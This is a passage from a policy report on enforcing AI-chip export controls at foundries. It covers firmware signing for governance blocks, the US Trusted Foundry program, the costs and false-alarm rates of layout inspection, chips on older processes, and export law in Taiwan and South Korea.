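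Designers usually combine the two. A short program in read-only memory loads the main firmware and checks that it carries a valid signature. The inspector can verify this program, and also the key for checking signatures if it is in the same memory. After that, trusting the block means trusting whoever can sign new firmware. If the designer holds the signing key, it can issue an update that leaves *permit* on forever, and no check at the foundry will reveal it. Nvidia, for instance, accidentally removed its own limit on cryptocurrency mining with an official driver. The law would have to give the signing key to the authority, or require signatures from both the authority and the designer. For location checks, CSET similarly recommends that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

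Read-only memory has the opposite drawback, since nobody can repair it. In 2018, security researchers published a flaw in the read-only startup program of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in Nintendo's Switch game console. The flaw let owners run any software, and Nintendo could not fix it in consoles it had already sold. An equivalence proof would have correctly confirmed that these chips matched the approved design, but it would not have revealed the flaw, because the approved design contained it too.

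Owners can also attack a block whose logic has no flaws. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Buhren, Jacob and colleagues briefly disturbed the supply voltage of AMD server processors while the built-in security processor was checking a key, which made it accept firmware the researchers had written. Equivalence proofs don't cover this, because they assume that every gate works correctly. The authority would have to attack sample chips in a laboratory before certifying the block, and again for each new manufacturing process, since the same circuit can react differently to a disturbance when its transistors are smaller.

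After delivery, the authority could ask a chip to report which firmware it is running and sign the answer with a key that only the block can use. The foundry can load a different key into each die during the wafer test and give the authority the matching list. A reply signed with a listed key would show that it came from a die the foundry made, unless somebody had extracted the key. The reply wouldn't reveal a disconnected *permit* wire, because B's block would answer correctly too.

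## What trusted-foundry programs verify

An inspector who approves a layout still has to trust the foundry to make that layout and nothing else. The US Defense Department has worked on this problem for more than twenty years. It orders custom chips for weapons and intelligence systems, and it worries that someone at the factory will copy or alter the design. BIS worries instead that a customer will deceive the factory, so the department's program has useful lessons about running a secure plant but few about spotting a dishonest customer.

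### From IBM to 83 suppliers

The Department of Defense and the National Security Agency (NSA) set up the Trusted Foundry program in 2003, according to NDIA's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2023), a presentation at a defense-industry conference. A 2004 contract with IBM gave the whole government access to the company's most advanced processes, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015). Military orders are small and unusual, so commercial foundries had little reason to want them.

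IBM could not supply everything, so the Defense Department began to accredit other companies. Its Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) runs the accreditation, which covers every stage from design and mask-making to packaging and testing. Accreditation also covers brokers, who manage orders, and aggregators, who combine several designs on one set of masks.

GAO counted 64 accredited suppliers in August 2014. By 6 September 2023 there were 83, counting a company's separate sites individually. The list included 51 companies, four government organizations and three universities, and 16 of the suppliers were foundries.

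The most advanced accredited process is much older than the ones used for leading AI chips. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) reports that DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometer process in March 2023, and that as of that August the Defense Department had no plan to accredit anything newer. Victoria Coleman, then the Air Force's chief scientist, led the review's panel of 27 experts. Twelve nanometers is still the most advanced process in a chart of the trusted suppliers' processes in NDIA's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2024). Nvidia's A100 and Huawei's 910B are both made on 7-nanometer processes, and GlobalFoundries stopped developing its own in 2018.

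### What Category 1A requires

DMEA's top category, 1A, covers suppliers of both classified and unclassified chips. A certificate that DMEA (2018) issued to the defense company BAE Systems came up for renewal after two years. The public documents give the requirements only in outline:

| Area | What the supplier needs |
|---|---|
| Site | A government security clearance for the facility |
| Staff | Personal clearances for people who handle classified work |
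| Data | Protection against disclosure of the design, and records of which version is current |
| Custody | A written plan, logs of materials and people, and staff who keep the material in sight |
| Audits | Regular checks by the company itself and by outsiders |

A supplier can make classified chips on a commercial production line, using the same machines that process commercial wafers before and after. Coleman's panel describes such work as a commercial process with extra steps. For example, the designers might work on a classified network, cleared employees might oversee the masks and wafers in the factory, and the packager might work in a secured room.

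Audits can show that a plant has these procedures and follows them, at least while the auditors are there, but not that every chip is sound. The panel concluded that the program assumes, without verifying, that normal commercial practice keeps chips free of tampering. The panel wrote that it is reasonable to believe that cleared employees haven't sabotaged a wafer, but impossible to prove it. Trusted suppliers claim more for their accreditation, presenting the custody records in their conference slides as assurance of the chip's integrity too. The records make tampering harder, but a cleared employee authorized to handle a mask can damage it without leaving a gap in the log.

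### Placing an order

The department's Instruction 5200.44 requires its offices to buy custom military chips for certain critical systems from accredited suppliers, as DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* explains. The instruction binds the offices but not their contractors, so an office has to write the requirement into its contracts.

Suppose a government office needs 2,000 radar chips. Its contractor can hire an accredited broker to arrange the whole job, or deal separately with an accredited design center, mask shop, foundry, tester and packager. DMEA's Trusted Access Program Office negotiates contracts for access to foundries for the whole government. Through those contracts, the radar office can share a prototype wafer with other customers and use a library of ready-made circuit blocks.

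The main contract is a ten-year agreement with GlobalFoundries from September 2023, with an initial award of $17.3 million and a ceiling of $3.1 billion, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*. Even if the department spent the full amount, it would average $310 million a year, only slightly more than Sophgo alone is thought to have spent at TSMC.

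The 83 suppliers held 193 accreditations for particular services, a little over two each on average. A chip therefore often passes through several companies, and the custody records have to cover every handover. Most of the department's chips are ordinary commercial products, so they never go through this system.

### What an inspector could borrow

DMEA expects trusted suppliers to protect chips against reverse engineering and "exposure of functionality", but a foundry inspecting a suspicious customer's layout would be trying to uncover that functionality. The program also has no procedure for detecting false statements by a customer, since the customer is the government or one of its contractors. The published criteria would not stop a Category 1A plant from accepting an order like Sophgo's, so only the export rules would prevent it.

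Four parts of the program could still help an inspector:

| Part | Purpose in the defense program | Possible use in layout inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared staff | Keep designs away from spies | Keep inspectors from leaking customers' designs |
| Control of masks | Prevent copying and tampering | Show that the foundry used the approved layout |
| Chain of custody | Account for chips until the government receives them | Show whether any dies went missing on the way to the packager |
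| Site audits | Check the plant's security | Check whether the foundry really screens its customers |

Control of masks would be the most valuable of these, because a foundry could otherwise get one layout approved and quietly use another. The inspector could calculate a cryptographic hash of the approved file, a short code that changes if anyone edits even one polygon. The mask shop would record that code with the serial numbers of the masks it made from the file, and the foundry would log which masks it used on each batch of wafers. If the designer later replaced one metal layer to disconnect a governance block, the new mask's number would not be on the approved list. Someone would have to guard the logs against tampering, and the foundry itself could falsify them, so an auditor should occasionally compare a finished die with the approved file.

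Custody records would need to cover rejected dies as well as good ones. If a batch of 25 wafers has 2,000 dies and the foundry ships 1,400, some of the other 600 may still be usable and worth stealing. Coleman's panel mentions a procedure for scrapped wafers among the controls for sensitive designs.

The defense program's custody chain ends when the government receives its chips, because the government has no reason to divert them. But Sophgo's dies seem to have been diverted after TSMC delivered them, so custody records for commercial chips would have to continue at least through the packager and preferably to the first buyer.

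Personal clearances would be hard to transfer because the US government generally grants them only to its own citizens, and TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan. Taiwan could vet the inspectors itself, or several governments could agree on a common procedure. Either way, a clearance shows only that a person is unlikely to leak secrets, not that they can recognize a disguised accelerator.

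Foundries would also have less reason to cooperate with audits of their customer screening. A supplier seeks DMEA's accreditation because it brings in orders, but a foundry that screens its customers well will lose some orders. An auditor paid by the government would therefore be more credible than one the foundry hired.

### When the plant is sold

In October 2014, IBM announced it would hand over its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company owned by Abu Dhabi. The business was in such poor shape that IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take it. When the transfer closed in July 2015, the Defense Department's only accredited source of leading-edge chips became foreign-owned, and no other supplier on DMEA's list could replace it.

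GAO blamed the Department of Defense for depending on one company and for not looking into alternatives a decade earlier, when an advisory board first called the matter urgent. In a budget document for fiscal 2018, the department estimated that about 30 percent of its major acquisition programs relied on the Trusted Foundry.

Other accredited plants have changed owners too. The former IBM plant in East Fishkill, New York, passed from GlobalFoundries to onsemi, an American chipmaker, at the end of 2022. SkyWater's plant in Minnesota first received Category 1A status in 2010, and DMEA accredited it again when SkyWater was founded in 2017, according to Defense and Munitions. In July 2026 the quantum-computing company IonQ completed its purchase of SkyWater for $1.8 billion. SkyWater still operates as a foundry under its own name (Evertiq's *IonQ receives approval to complete $1.8B acquisition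 of SkyWater* (2026)).

DMEA accredits a site because it trusts the people and procedures there. A new owner can change both, although none of these sales is evidence that a plant became less secure. A sale does not make test results for chips made before it any less reliable.

### Evidence from the factory

The department also looked beyond accredited plants because they couldn't make some of the chips it wanted. A new generation of military GPS receivers, for example, needed a chip more advanced than any accredited plant could then produce. Officials refused the receiver program's requests for an exemption. The program's managers then identified the risks of using a commercial foundry and how to reduce each one, and the department approved this approach as a pilot. Getting access to the technology took more than two years.

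One measure was to keep the chips' military features hidden until somebody loads the necessary data after manufacture. The State Department ruled that the chips, as they leave the factory, don't fall under US arms-export rules. Hiding the features was a sensible way to protect a military secret from a foundry, but a dishonest designer could use the same approach to get a forbidden chip past an inspector, much like reconfigurable logic that looks blank in a layout.

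In the GPS program, the Defense Department required its vendors to hand over all their design information. Because of confidentiality agreements and data rights, the files lacked some critical blocks from other companies, which limited the department's ability to rebuild the design and check it independently. Even a paying customer with the department's influence couldn't get everything from its vendors, so an export-control inspector would do better to ask for the foundry's merged file.

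The department named its new approach "quantifiable assurance". It relies on records that modern factories already collect to keep their yields high. Analysts might notice that one batch waited unusually long between two machines, which could have given someone a chance to tamper with it. They might also find that the foundry treated the batch differently from others, or made more wafers than the customer ordered.

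A pilot project called RAMP tried this on three chips, two made by Intel and one by GlobalFoundries. Coleman's panel reported that the designers and foundries could supply nearly all the requested records from their normal work. However, they compiled the records by hand in different formats, and companies' reluctance to share proprietary data was a major obstacle. The review of the manufacturing records was unfinished in August 2023. The pilot is good evidence that foundries can produce such records, but it gives little reason to think analysts would detect sabotage in them.

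The Department of Defense missed Congress's deadline of 1 January 2021 to set new security standards for its chip supply. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense’s Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) attributes the delay to a late start, the pandemic and staff turnover. The department had wanted the NSA to help lead the work, but the NSA declined in April 2021 because it couldn't expand its capacity in time.

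The panel also disliked the name because it thought assurance could be judged from evidence but not measured. Factory records cannot be used to calculate the probability that a chip is safe.

### The NSA's levels of assurance

The NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) defines three levels of assurance for custom chips, including FPGAs. A program chooses a level based on how much harm the country would suffer if the whole system failed or an enemy subverted it, and on how much the system depends on the chip. Level 1 is for systems whose failure would noticeably weaken a government capability but leave essential capabilities intact.

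NSA wrote its detailed instructions for FPGAs first. Its list of reports, *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, shows that the first two on application-specific chips, which have fixed circuits, came out on 25 August 2026. One catalogs threats in 18 categories, and the other sets out practices for Level 1. Reports on the two higher levels are still to come.

Rambus, which sells security circuits for chips, published a detailed summary of the threats, which begin with tampering in the design requirements and continue through design software, licensed blocks, tape-out, wafer production, packaging and delivery. To judge a Level 1 threat, a program considers the access, technology and investment an attacker would need, the value of the result, and how well the attack could be aimed at a particular target. It then chooses from several countermeasures.

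Even with the August guidance, programs must use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver. If any part of the work takes place outside the accredited system, the NSA recommends further checks on that part. For instance, a program that uses an accredited foundry might still have to examine a circuit block that its designer licensed from an ordinary commercial vendor.

An export-control inspector could use the catalog as a checklist of places where somebody might alter a chip after approval. But the guidance mainly covers single-die packages, so most AI accelerators, which include stacks of HBM, would be outside its main scope. It also leaves out firmware, which could switch off a governance block after delivery.

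### Why accredited sites are still needed

Evidence about a chip can't show who has seen its design. If an employee photographs a classified layout and sells the pictures, the chips will be unaffected and the factory's records may look normal. Apart from split manufacturing, the only real protections against this are clearances and restricted access, which sometimes fail.

Accredited sites are also useful for old chips. The military keeps equipment for decades, and many of its parts come from factories with little automation, which don't collect the data that the newer method needs. Coleman's panel thought more data would add little to what careful people already provide in those plants. It also thought extra human controls at the most advanced plants would be expensive and bring little benefit. The panel therefore recommended keeping both methods and combining them for the most sensitive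 chips.

Nobody knows how much it would cost to add a classified process to a modern commercial plant. The panel had seen estimates from $200 million to $5 billion and found none of them credible without further analysis.

The panel was more confident that money should not go to protecting mask-making and wafer production. For advanced chips, it considered these stages the least vulnerable to attack, because an outsider would struggle to change anything there without being noticed. It considered design, testing and packaging riskier, yet the department had concentrated on guarding the factory. The panel was concerned with sabotage rather than smuggling, but custody controls for AI chips should probably follow the same priority, because a better-guarded wafer plant would not have affected where Sophgo's dies went after delivery.

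## Error rates, cost, secrecy and reach

In 2025, TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers, using 305 manufacturing technologies. Almost all of these must have been lawful, so if TSMC had inspected every layout, even a small error rate would have produced far more false alarms than correct ones.

### Twelve accelerators among 12,000 designs

Suppose a foundry inspects 12,000 designs in a year, and 12 of them are AI accelerators that their designers have passed off as something else. The inspection catches 90 percent of the accelerators and wrongly flags 2 percent of the lawful designs:

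real alarms = 12 × 0.90 ≈ 11

false alarms = 11,988 × 0.02 ≈ 240

About 4 percent of the flagged designs are concealed accelerators, so a foundry that refused every flagged order would turn away 22 lawful designs for each accelerator it stopped. The inspection would still miss one accelerator. TSMC makes an average of 24 products per customer, and a customer with that many would have a 38 percent chance (1 − 0.98²⁴) of at least one false alarm.

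The error rates are invented because no test has been published. Twelve accelerators is probably too many, since the Sophgo order is the only publicly documented case at TSMC. If there were only one, the inspector would get about 240 false alarms and at most one correct alarm. After clearing a hundred legitimate designs in a row, most people would check the next one less carefully.

The number of designs is probably too high as well, because TSMC's count includes products it has been making for years. TSMC made 11,878 products in 2024, so at least 800 of those it made in 2025 were new. If the average product stays in production for five years, about 2,500 are new each year, and inspecting them would cause 50 false alarms. The older products would need only one inspection unless their designers revised them.

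### Sorting by node and size first

A foundry can reduce false alarms by inspecting only designs that could plausibly be accelerators. TSMC doesn't publish how many of its designs use the 16/14-nanometer node or newer. Processes of 7 nanometers and below brought in 74 percent of its wafer revenue in 2025 (TSMC, 2026), but their share of designs must be much smaller, because these wafers are expensive and a few phone and AI processors use many of them. The table assumes that 20 percent of the 12,000 designs use an advanced process, and that a quarter of those are large or have links to other dies.

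| What the foundry inspects | Lawful designs wrongly flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12,000 designs | 2% | 11 | 240 | 4% |
| 2,400 advanced designs | 2% | 11 | 48 | 18% |
| 600 advanced designs that are large or have die links | 2% | 11 | 12 | 48% |
| The same 600 designs | 10% | 11 | 59 | 16% |

The last row is more realistic than the one above it. Most small chips look nothing like an accelerator, so an inspector would rarely flag them even without sorting. The 600 remaining designs include the graphics processors, network chips and FPGAs that are easiest to mistake for an accelerator. Sorting saves a lot of work, but it removes fewer false alarms than in the simple calculation.

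Sorting can also make the foundry miss accelerators. If three of the 12 dishonest designers split their processors into small dies without links, the foundry would never inspect those dies, and it would catch about eight accelerators instead of 11.

An alarm shouldn't lead directly to a refusal. The foundry could first check who licensed the design's circuit blocks and who has agreed to buy the chip. Suppose this second check clears 95 percent of the lawful designs and confirms 90 percent of the accelerators. Of the 70 alarms in the last row, about ten accelerators and three lawful chips would still be flagged. The second check helps only if its errors differ from those of the first, and a second engineer who looks at the same layout may well misjudge the same graphics processor.

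### Money and delay

If automated inspection costs $10,000 per design and an engineer's investigation of an alarm costs $100,000, inspecting all 12,000 designs would cost about $145 million a year. Inspecting only the 600 would cost about $13 million, even with the higher rate of false alarms. These prices are guesses, but unless they are far too low, cost would not be a serious obstacle for a company of TSMC's size.

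Delay could be more expensive. If 240 false alarms each held up a chip by two weeks, and each chip had expected sales of $100 million a year, designers would postpone about $920 million in sales. Some would miss a phone launch or lose a customer to a competitor.

The foundry can avoid most of the delay by making the masks and starting production during the inspection, and holding back only the delivery. Production takes three months, which should be enough time for a second look at a flagged design. If the foundry then refused to deliver the chips, a set of masks and some wafers would be wasted, so the contract should make the designer pay for them if its description of the chip was false. Inspecting during production is no less secure than inspecting beforehand, as long as the dies stay at the foundry until the design passes.

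### Who should look at the layouts

| Inspector | Information available | Cost and delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The foundry | The merged layout and the customer's earlier orders | Lowest cost; days | It loses revenue if it finds an accelerator |
| A government office | The layout, intelligence and reports from other foundries | Highest cost; weeks or more | Designers may not trust it with their secrets |
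| An independent laboratory | The layout and whatever the designer adds | Substantial fees; weeks to months | It may want to please whoever pays it |
| Software that reports only a verdict | The layout, which no person sees | Cheap once it exists; hours to days | Nobody can tell why it flagged a chip |

The costs and delays in the table are rough judgments. The foundry already has everything it needs to extract the circuit, but it also has the worst conflict of interest. A customer like Sophgo may bring in $250 million a year, and the foundry keeps the order if it finds nothing wrong. Outside auditors could reduce this conflict by submitting disguised accelerator layouts under false names and checking whether the foundry catches them.

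A government office could combine what it learns from several foundries, but it would have to hire chip engineers away from companies that pay them better. Foreign designers would also have to let officials study their unreleased products. A European company might reasonably worry that the US government would favor American competitors.

Independent laboratories already examine some very sensitive chips, including those in bank cards and passports. The makers of these chips show the laboratories design documents to get a security certificate that their customers demand, and the process usually takes months. A designer of ordinary processors would gain only permission to sell its chip from an inspection, so it would have more reason to choose the most lenient laboratory. A government could prevent this by assigning the laboratories itself.

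Verdict-only software would run on a sealed computer at the foundry. It would report whether it had flagged the design and give the file's hash, which would be used to check the masks. In the example with a 2 percent error rate, 98 percent of lawful designs would pass without anyone seeing them. An engineer would still have to examine the other 2 percent, because the designer of a wrongly flagged chip needs a way to appeal.

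The foundry also shouldn't let designers run the software on drafts, because a dishonest designer could keep changing its accelerator until the software stopped flagging it.

The best arrangement is probably to run such software on the large advanced designs, have a small team at the foundry investigate the designs it flags, and let outside auditors test both the software and the team. This would expose only a few dozen lawful designs a year to people who would not otherwise see them, and the files would never leave the foundry.

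### What designers fear

Designers have good reason to worry about leaks. In April 2026, a Taiwanese court sentenced an engineer at the equipment maker Tokyo Electron to ten years in prison for stealing data from TSMC, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China to align with US* (2026). Five months earlier, prosecutors had searched the homes of a former TSMC executive suspected of leaking secrets to Intel. Both cases concern TSMC's own secrets, but they show that even a company that guards its information closely can have trouble preventing leaks.

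A rival couldn't simply send a stolen layout to another foundry, because the shapes follow one factory's rules. But the rival could still learn from the layout how the chip divides up its work and what the designer plans to sell next year. This information is most valuable before the chip goes on sale. Afterward, the rival can buy the chip and take it apart, although that takes longer than reading a file.

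An office that kept copies of every customer's layouts would be an attractive target for spies. The inspectors should therefore work on the foundry's computers and keep only their findings and a hash of each layout file.

### Fixed limits or inspection

BIS and the US chip industry both favor rules based on simple numbers. BIS doubts that foundries can judge a chip's performance from its design file. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked for "straightforward compliance obligations" and proposed more numerical exemptions, but didn't discuss layout inspection.

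Fixed limits on die size and transistor count let honest designers estimate whether a chip will comply before they spend two years developing it. An inspector rules on the layout only after the development money has been spent. The limits also protect trade secrets, since a foundry can measure a die without studying its circuits. They are hard to evade because a designer who disguises a multiplier still can't hide a die of 665 square millimeters from the company that makes it.

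Scher, in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, wants inspectors to examine the designs themselves, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also assumes they will. Both papers are about verifying an international agreement. BIS can trust designers from friendly countries, but governments that distrust each other would be unlikely to agree on whose designers to trust.

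Inspecting submitted layouts could help close two gaps in BIS's rule, which can miss fast chips with few transistors, like Groq's, and chips that a front company in an allied country describes in a false datasheet.

Inspection could also allow chips that fixed limits block unnecessarily, such as the Chinese television chips that now need a license. China accounted for 9 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2025, so foundries have a reason to look for ways to serve the harmless part of that market. A Chinese designer might gladly hand over its layout if passing inspection meant it no longer needed a license.

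For that purpose, the inspector could use a much stricter test. A designer flagged by mistake would only have to apply for a license, as it does now, so it might be acceptable to flag 20 percent of lawful designs to miss fewer accelerators. That rate would be too high for a foundry that inspected every customer's designs.

The fixed limits should stay, because they cost little and would have stopped Sophgo's order. Inspection would add the most for large dies from little-known authorized designers. But if a law required a governance block on the chip, fixed limits would not help determine whether it was there.

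### Foundries in China

These checks work only at foundries willing to run them. SMIC has been making 7-nanometer processors for Huawei's phones since at least 2023, and it has no reason to refuse to make Huawei's AI chips. The US tries to hold back foundries like SMIC by restricting the machines they can buy. The US can get TSMC to run the checks at its plant in Nanjing, which makes 16-nanometer chips, but only because TSMC depends on American technology and wants to keep its other business.

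Suppose a Chinese plant processes 5,000 wafers a month for Huawei, each with room for 80 dies the size of the 910B's. If 30 percent of the dies work, the plant produces about 1.4 million good dies a year. In two years it would roughly match the number TSMC is thought to have made for Sophgo. SMIC's actual output and yield are not public, but even a modest plant could make up for many refused orders.

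Checks at TSMC are most valuable while Chinese plants can't make enough chips, because each die that Huawei has to get from a Chinese plant instead uses capacity that another Chinese customer wanted. If China built enough advanced factories, the same checks would mainly shift orders from TSMC to Chinese foundries.

An international agreement could cover Chinese plants too, but inspectors would need regular access to their mask records and wafer counts. They would also have to check for plants the government hadn't declared. Chinese and American designers would both worry about foreign inspectors, which is another argument for software that reports only a verdict.

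### AI chips on older processes

The foundry rule does not cover flat-transistor processes older than 16/14 nanometers, including the 28-nanometer generation that several Chinese foundries offer. The figures TSMC gave when it introduced its newer processes allow a rough estimate of how much worse an AI chip would be if it were made on one of these older processes.

| Newer process compared with older | Transistors in the same area | Energy per operation at the same speed |
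|---|---|---|
| 16 nm with 28 nm | 2.0 times | 70% less |
| 10 nm with 16 nm | 2.0 times | 35% less |
| 7 nm with 10 nm | 1.6 times | 40% less |
| 5 nm with 7 nm | 1.8 times | 30% less |

Multiplying the first three rows gives 6.4 times as many transistors in the same area at 7 nanometers as at 28, and 88 percent less energy per operation. A 28-nanometer die as large as Nvidia's A100 and running at the same speed would have a TPP of about 780 instead of 4,992. Matching one A100 would take between six and seven of these dies and about 3,400 watts instead of 400. TSMC's figures describe favorable cases, and the energy used for memory and communication doesn't scale in the same way, so the actual increase in dies and power could be noticeably smaller or larger.

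A specialized design can recover part of the loss. Google's first TPU used a 28-nanometer process and a die of at most 331 square millimeters. Its TPP of about 730 gives a performance density of at least 2.2 per square millimeter, more than a third of the A100's. It reached this density partly by handling only integers, which made it unsuitable for training large models.

A 28-nanometer die the size of the A100 with the TPU's performance density would have a TPP of about 1,800, well below the 4,800 limit. BIS's performance density test wouldn't flag the die either, because the test excludes dies with flat transistors.

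A small system would be feasible. To match 1,000 A100s, an owner would need about 6,400 large dies of the less efficient design, or fewer than 130 wafers at 50 good dies per wafer. The system would use about 3.4 megawatts, and an army or intelligence agency could easily afford that much power.

Matching a leading training cluster would be much harder. Nvidia's B200 from 2024 has two large dies that TSMC makes on a version of its 5-nanometer process. Replacing 100,000 B200s with the same design at 28 nanometers would take about 2.3 million large dies and increase power use from 100 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts. The dies would fit on about 46,000 wafers, so factories might be able to make that many. The main difficulty would be connecting millions of dies closely enough to train one model.

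BIS therefore drew the line in a sensible place, since the step from 28 to 16 nanometers brought the largest energy saving in the table. It could still ask foundries to report very large 28-nanometer dies from unfamiliar designers. Few ordinary products need such dies, and a foundry already knows the size of every die it makes.

### The law in Taiwan and South Korea

American rules apply to TSMC and Samsung through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 amendments kept this rule's worldwide reach for advanced chips. BIS can fine a foundry or cut it off from American suppliers, but it needs the local authorities and a local law to search a front company's office in Taipei or arrest the manager.

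In June 2026, Taipei Times reported that Taiwan didn't treat unauthorized exports of AI chips to China as a crime. Officials could warn sellers that they might be breaking American rules, but prosecutors had to find another offense. When prosecutors made their first known arrests for AI chip smuggling in May, they accused the suspects of falsifying documents. Since June 2025, Taiwanese companies had needed permission to do business with Huawei and SMIC, but not with other Chinese customers. Neither Sophgo nor Huawei was on Taiwan's list of restricted customers when TSMC shipped Sophgo's dies.

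Taiwan promised to change this in a trade agreement with the United States. In October, Economy Minister Kung Ming-hsin confirmed a plan to add AI servers and advanced chips to the list of controlled exports. Violators could face up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. The fine would be trivial for an order like Sophgo's, so the threat of prison matters more. The maximum sentence would be half what the Tokyo Electron engineer received for stealing TSMC's data.

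The legislature held a hearing on the Foreign Trade Act on 2 November. *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國* (許, 2026) reports that the existing list for China covers only 12 types of chip-making equipment and no finished chips. Some legislators want to add an Article 13-2 that would cover certain chips, raise the penalties, prohibit shipments through third countries and require courts to confiscate the profits. Lin Chin-fu, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, argued that the ministry could achieve the same goal by issuing a longer list under the current law. That would be quicker to set up and update, but confiscation and higher penalties would still need legislation.

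Two days later, Chuang (2026) reported in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* that the ministry plans to align Taiwan's rules with the American foreign direct product rule. The ministry was still reviewing the expansion in early December, according to *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal* (Hürriyet Daily News).

The planned law would have made Sophgo's alleged scheme riskier, but might not have exposed it. Taiwan is likely to set a performance threshold, as the US does, and Sophgo could have lied to Taiwanese officials about the chip's speed too. The law would be more useful against a front company in Taiwan, because its managers could go to prison there. None of the proposals described in this coverage would require a foundry to inspect layouts, although Taiwan's government is best placed to impose that duty on TSMC.

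South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires permission to export goods on a strategic list, which comes mainly from international agreements. Those agreements have no equivalent of the American thresholds for AI chips, so Samsung could break the foundry rule without necessarily breaking Korean law. Another law restricts the export of technology the government considers vital to the country, including some chip manufacturing technology. A layout file can reveal details of Samsung's process, so a foreign inspector might need official approval to take one out of Korea.

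Korean companies have strong commercial reasons to follow the American rules anyway. The approved packagers that 이 lists include Samsung and smaller firms such as Nepes and LB Semicon, which would lose business if BIS removed them. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and stricter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion of its November rule. This pressure works on companies with a reputation and a factory to protect. A shell company has neither, and only local police and prosecutors can easily reach the people behind it.
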